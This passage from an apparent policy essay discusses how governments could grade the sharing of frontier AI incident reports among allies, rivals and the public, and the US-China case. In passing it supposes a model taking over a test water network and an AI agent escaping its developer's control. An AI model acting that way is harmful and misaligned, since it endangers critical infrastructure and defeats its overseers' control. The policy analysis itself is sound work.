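A reporting law would weaken part of the case for restricting what the institutes share. Thurnherr worries that companies will stop cooperating with the institutes if they share too much, but acknowledges that this matters less if governments can compel companies to report. Companies could still do only the minimum, so their goodwill would still matter somewhat. The risk of leaks would also remain.

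Thurnherr also recommends splitting the categories more finely and suggests that less detailed incident reports might be shareable. The two-part form splits test results in this way. "The model took over a test water network in 10 of 10 runs" is a test result from before release, and so are the prompts that made it succeed, but the prompts would do far more damage if attackers got them. The form therefore keeps the prompts in the annex. A foreign laboratory can't repeat the test without them, so a close ally with its own testers should be able to ask for them under paragraph 10.

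The sender can then grade the content by recipient:

| Recipient | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ally with a confidentiality arrangement | Part A, plus any annex items it needs | At once, marked "suspected" if necessary |
| Other government | Part A | Once a different test has confirmed the finding |
| Rival | Part A without the developer's name or the time and cost | Once the sender's own defenders have started work, and at least 30 days before release |
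| Public | The affected domain and advice | When wide action matters more than secrecy |

For Tern 4, an ally could hear of the danger in the first week of March. A rival would hear by 2 May, 30 days before the planned release. If the full report arrived on 17 March and confirmed the finding, the sender's own water companies would have about six weeks' head start. These delays shouldn't apply if someone has stolen the weights or the model has escaped, because the danger may then reach every country at once.

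The United States did something like this with the cryptographic weaknesses. It told Britain through classified channels and gave the public general advice. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used on websites. Listing several methods reveals less than naming only the weak one, and operators could still act on the guidance. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, the same day, eight large technology companies backed the faster move to new standards.

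The public version probably contained too little detail, though. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that by the next day, experts were urging calm and telling businesses there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Readers who get too little information will guess the rest, so a sender that cuts Part A should still include how serious the danger is and who could exploit it.

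### Where the objection still holds

Grading works least well between the United States and China. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Lim and Kok reported that China called the accusation groundless. An American official who believes the accusation will not want to tell Beijing that a model on sale has a valuable new skill, because that would tell the copiers which model to query and what to query it about. Removing the developer's name helps only a little, because the United States has about five frontier laboratories and even a blind guess would be right one time in five.

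Grading also can't hide that the capability exists, which matters most when the capability is a surprise. Chinese laboratories can already learn from AISI's published results that models are getting better at breaking into networks. But knowing that there is a weakness to find in widely used mathematics makes the search far more attractive, and the US government announced even that publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their own research partly by arguing that American laboratories aren't the only ones working on such problems, and that holding back legitimate work wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, a rival gains less from a warning than it first appears, provided that the sender withholds the method.

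The objection is strongest for cyber capabilities that a rival's intelligence service could use at once, such as an attack on unpatched pump controls. The United States might reasonably wait until most of its own and its allies' operators have patched their controls before warning China, or send China nothing. China would then be less prepared for an attack by criminals, and the United States has to accept that risk openly.

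It is weaker for dangers that neither government could easily turn to its advantage, such as an agent that escapes its developer's control or a model that can help a small group cause a pandemic. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to establish strategic trust before setting up an alert system, but they do need to accept that they share vulnerabilities. Bessent has also described the planned dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks, while cautioning that the two countries' interests won't always align, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The two governments could therefore start by agreeing to exchange Part A in cases of loss of control and biological misuse, and decide case by case whether to share cyber findings.

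Governments might also borrow a rule that Kolt and colleagues propose for companies, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. They should apply it to follow-up answers but not to the warning itself. If the United States didn't warn China about an escaped AI agent because China had shared no information that year, American networks would be at risk too.

The two governments might still send each other little. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert system was readily achievable but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. Earlier direct lines have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing is also wary of letting AI knowledge leave the country. Its ministries have proposed export controls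 on 23 AI technologies, partly, they say, to stop the technology from spreading improperly, EconoTimes reported. When telling Washington about a model from Hangzhou, Chinese officials would probably cut as much from Part A as American officials would.
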